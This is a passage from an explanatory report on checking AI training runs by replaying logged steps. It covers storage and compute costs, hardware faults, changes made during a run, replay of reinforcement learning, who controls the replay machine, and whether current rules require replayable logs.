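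Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a similar window that holds only the weights. For a model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each, they estimate that the window would take 810 GB per step, or 81 TB for 100 steps. An auditor would also need the optimizer values to check an Adam update.

All these figures assume that the auditor uses the same type of GPU as the trainer. Making the run repeatable on that hardware might add as much as about 500,000 GPU-hours, if the 8.2% overhead also applied at this scale. Making it reproducible on other hardware would increase the total from 6.25 million GPU-hours to about 31 million, given the roughly fivefold slowdown that Donaghy and colleagues measured for Open-1B. A commercial developer would be much more likely to accept the smaller increase, but then only people with a large cluster of the same GPUs could check the log.

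### When an honest log contains a wrong step

Silent data corruption can also make an honest trainer fail an audit. If a defective chip returns a wrong number and nobody notices, the log will contain a result that no properly working machine can reproduce. At the rate Google expected, a three-month run would have about 6 to 13 such errors. If ten remained in the log, an auditor who replayed 1% of the steps would have about a 10% chance of checking at least one step with an error.

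The trainer could rerun the step on a healthy machine and confirm that the auditor is right. But it could not prove that the wrong entry was an accident, and a dishonest trainer would offer the same excuse. The auditor could refuse all excuses, which would give trainers a strong reason to check their own steps and correct errors before sealing the log. If it accepts some, it should limit their number and also examine what each error changed, because one false step is enough to replace a batch.

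### Changes during the run

To replay a step, the auditor must know the training settings used at that step. Developers change many of these settings during a large run. DeepSeek planned several changes in advance, including larger batches, longer text sequences, a switch to another attention method and a falling learning rate. An auditor can treat planned changes as part of the original specification.

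Unplanned changes are harder to deal with. Suppose the trainer in the earlier one-weight example halves the learning rate to 0.05 after step 1. Step 2 then moves the weight from 1.8 to 2.06. An auditor following the original plan gets 2.32 and reports a mismatch. If the trainer recorded the change before step 2, the auditor can apply it and also get 2.06.

DeepSeek made unplanned changes because the loss sometimes rose suddenly during training. Returning to an earlier state helped only temporarily. The engineers linked the spikes to how the model assigned tokens to experts, so they began choosing the experts with weights from a slightly earlier step. When the training program detects a spike, it automatically goes back a short way, uses this method for a while, and then returns to normal training.

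If the training program chooses experts for step 1,000 with the weights from step 990, the log must include either those older weights or the choices made with them. An auditor who has only the weights from step 1,000 might send some tokens to different experts and get the wrong result. If the log includes only the choices, the auditor can replay the step but cannot check that the trainer chose the experts correctly.

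Automatic rules are easier to audit than an engineer's decisions, because the auditor can check whether the rule applied. The written rule for Open-1B's run was to skip an update whenever the length of the gradient exceeded 5. But the statistics that Donaghy and colleagues published show a length of 7.06 at step 247, where the program did not skip the update. The rule presumably did not apply that early in the run, but their description doesn't mention an exception. An auditor who followed the written rule would wrongly skip that update, so a specification has to include such details or the exact code.

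| Change | What the auditor needs | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after a failure | The full state at the restart | Whether the trainer discarded steps because it disliked the result |
| Skipped batch | The skipped batch and the rule or decision | Whether the trainer wanted to keep particular examples out |
| New learning rate | The new value and the step where it starts | Why the trainer changed it |
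| Return to an earlier state | The abandoned steps as well as the new ones | How many other attempts the trainer left out of the log |
| Corrected code | Both versions and the step where the new one starts | Whether the new code does only what the trainer claims |

These decisions can restore some of the freedom that early commitments take from a dishonest trainer. A committed data order prevents the trainer from arranging batches as it likes, but a trainer that can skip any batch without giving a reason can still shape what the model learns. If it can return to an earlier state, it can also try several continuations and keep the one it prefers.

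The auditor and trainer could agree on a fixed list of permitted rules before the run, with a small allowance for other changes. The trainer would record each change, with a reason, in the committed log before the next step. The auditor would replay every step where a change took effect and a random sample of the rest. If there were 50 changes in the imaginary run and the trainer had saved the state before each, this would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

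### Reinforcement learning

Each pretraining step uses data that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its own training data, such as answers to questions or commands for software tools. A program or another model scores these outputs, and the trainer updates the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

If the log includes the outputs and scores, an auditor can replay the update like any other training step, but also has to check whether the model produced those outputs and whether the scores are correct.

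Repeating the outputs is difficult because a tiny difference in a probability can change a word. Suppose the program draws the random number 0.63 and picks the first of two words if that word's probability is above 0.63. On the trainer's GPU the probability is 0.62999, so the program picks the second word. On the auditor's GPU it is 0.63001, so the program picks the first. The two texts may be completely different from then on.

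An auditor can avoid this by keeping the recorded text. The auditor runs the whole text through the model once, calculates the probability of every token, and checks that the logged random numbers lead to the logged tokens. Small differences matter only when a random number is very close to a boundary, so the auditor can allow a narrow margin there. If the trainer wrote an output by hand and claimed it came from the model, many of its tokens would probably fail this check.

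The probabilities can vary even on the same GPU, because a server processes requests in batches and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from the company Thinking Machines Lab that removes this effect. The software gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an eight-billion-weight model, with an overhead of about 61.5%. Developers of the SGLang inference software later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

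Developers often use one program to generate outputs and another to update the weights. *Detent* (2026) notes that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token, but it also lists four systems that make the probabilities match bit for bit. DeepSeek designed its own software so that the result of one request does not depend on other requests, aiming for bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use.

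DeepSeek also keeps two kinds of log that would be useful in an audit. One records each token as soon as the model generates it, so that generation can resume after an interruption. If the program restarted unfinished outputs from the beginning, short ones would be more likely to be completed, and the model would gradually learn to write less. The other log records, in order, every command the model runs in its sandboxes, which are isolated computers, and the result of each command. DeepSeek says it can faithfully reproduce any past session from this log.

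When training resumes after an interruption, the system returns the stored results instead of running the commands again. This prevents damage from commands that should run only once, such as one that adds an entry to a database. Reading back a stored result does not show that it was correct, so an auditor would have to run the commands again in a fresh sandbox with the same files and software. If a command used a live website that has since changed, the auditor would also need a trustworthy record of what the website returned at the time.

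*Auditability Is Not One Property* tests the replay of such records under much easier conditions, using two small control tasks, one of which is balancing a pole on a moving cart. The auditor resets the simulator with the logged random seed, repeats every logged action and compares the results with the log. A match confirms that the logged actions produce the recorded results in that version of the simulator. It does not verify the weight updates or reveal what the model has learned. The study used only one hardware and software setup, so it did not show whether the simulator would give the same results on another machine.

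Replay is also harder when a trainer keeps its GPUs busy by generating new outputs while it updates the weights. An output may then come from older weights, and a long one may come from several versions. The log has to record which version produced each token, and the trainer has to keep those versions or be able to recreate them.

An audit of the final model may also have to cover other models. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and programming, and then trained a single model to imitate them. To replay a step of this last stage, an auditor would need the relevant specialists' weights or their recorded outputs. The auditor would also have to check the specialists' training logs to find out where their behaviour came from.

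### Rules that rely on replay

In 2023, Shavit proposed that inspectors check developers' training transcripts. He judged that zero-knowledge proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion for frontier models. Peigné-Lefebvre's group proposes combining such proofs with replay.

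They compare the problem with arms control. Inspectors check declared nuclear and chemical facilities under international treaties, while the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. They argue that a method for checking training has to exist before governments start negotiating an agreement that depends on it.

One immediate use would be to check how much computation a developer used. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The imaginary run above would use 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the same formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. The DeepSeek estimate leaves out attention and all later training, so the real total could well be above the threshold.

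Replay is well suited to checking such a total. The auditor can replay a few steps to confirm how much computation they took, then multiply by the number of steps in the log. If the developer left out every second step to halve the total, every logged transition would be false, so replaying even one would expose the omission. However, replay would not reveal runs missing from the logs.

### Who has to trust the replay machine?

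In 2026, people working on verification were still debating who should provide the machine that replays the steps in a check between rival countries or companies. Much of the debate concerned a possible agreement that would let developers run existing models but restrict the training of new ones. Under such an agreement, network devices would record what goes in and out of a data centre's computers, and a separate machine would recompute a sample of the outputs.

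If the auditor controls that machine, it can be sure which program runs, but the developer must put its weights and methods on someone else's machine. Some people think this is acceptable if the machine can send out only a little data. At 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion weights of one byte each would take about 250 years. Others worry more about smaller secrets. A 20-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than three minutes to send, and users' private messages could leak just as quickly.

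If the developer controls the machine, the auditor cannot be sure which program ran, but could still check how much data goes in and out and how long each computation takes. This might be enough to distinguish running a model from training one, because answering a question takes little input while a training step changes terabytes of stored values. These checks would not show whether a declared training step used the declared data and program.

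Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues face the same choice with the devices that record network traffic. They prefer a device that the auditor owns and installs. A weaker version uses a network card in the developer's own cluster, running software whose signature the auditor can check. Developers could adopt the card sooner, but it would protect less against a government or company able to tamper with it or its supply chain. Neither device records the data that GPUs exchange within a single machine.

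### Does anyone have to keep replayable logs?

Current rules on training computation do not depend on replay. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the EU relies on developers to report whether they have crossed its threshold. A United States executive order, revoked in 2025, also relied on developers' reports and set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

A developer can report a total without keeping the checkpoints and batches that an auditor would need to replay a step. Other laws, audit standards or company policies might require more detailed records, but as of October 2026 there seems to be no clear public example of one requiring a replayable training log. DeepSeek's logs and Google's deterministic systems serve the companies' own engineering needs, and neither company promises outsiders access to them in its report.

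A law requiring replayable logs would need to be specific. If it required only "training records", a developer could comply by keeping loss graphs and a list of datasets, which wouldn't let anyone replay a single step. The law would have to require the full training state at set intervals, the exact batches and software, every change during the run, and a commitment made before the auditor chooses what to check. It would also have to state who must provide compatible hardware and how long the developer must keep the records. Those records would take up 36,000 TB for the imaginary run with a checkpoint every 100 steps.
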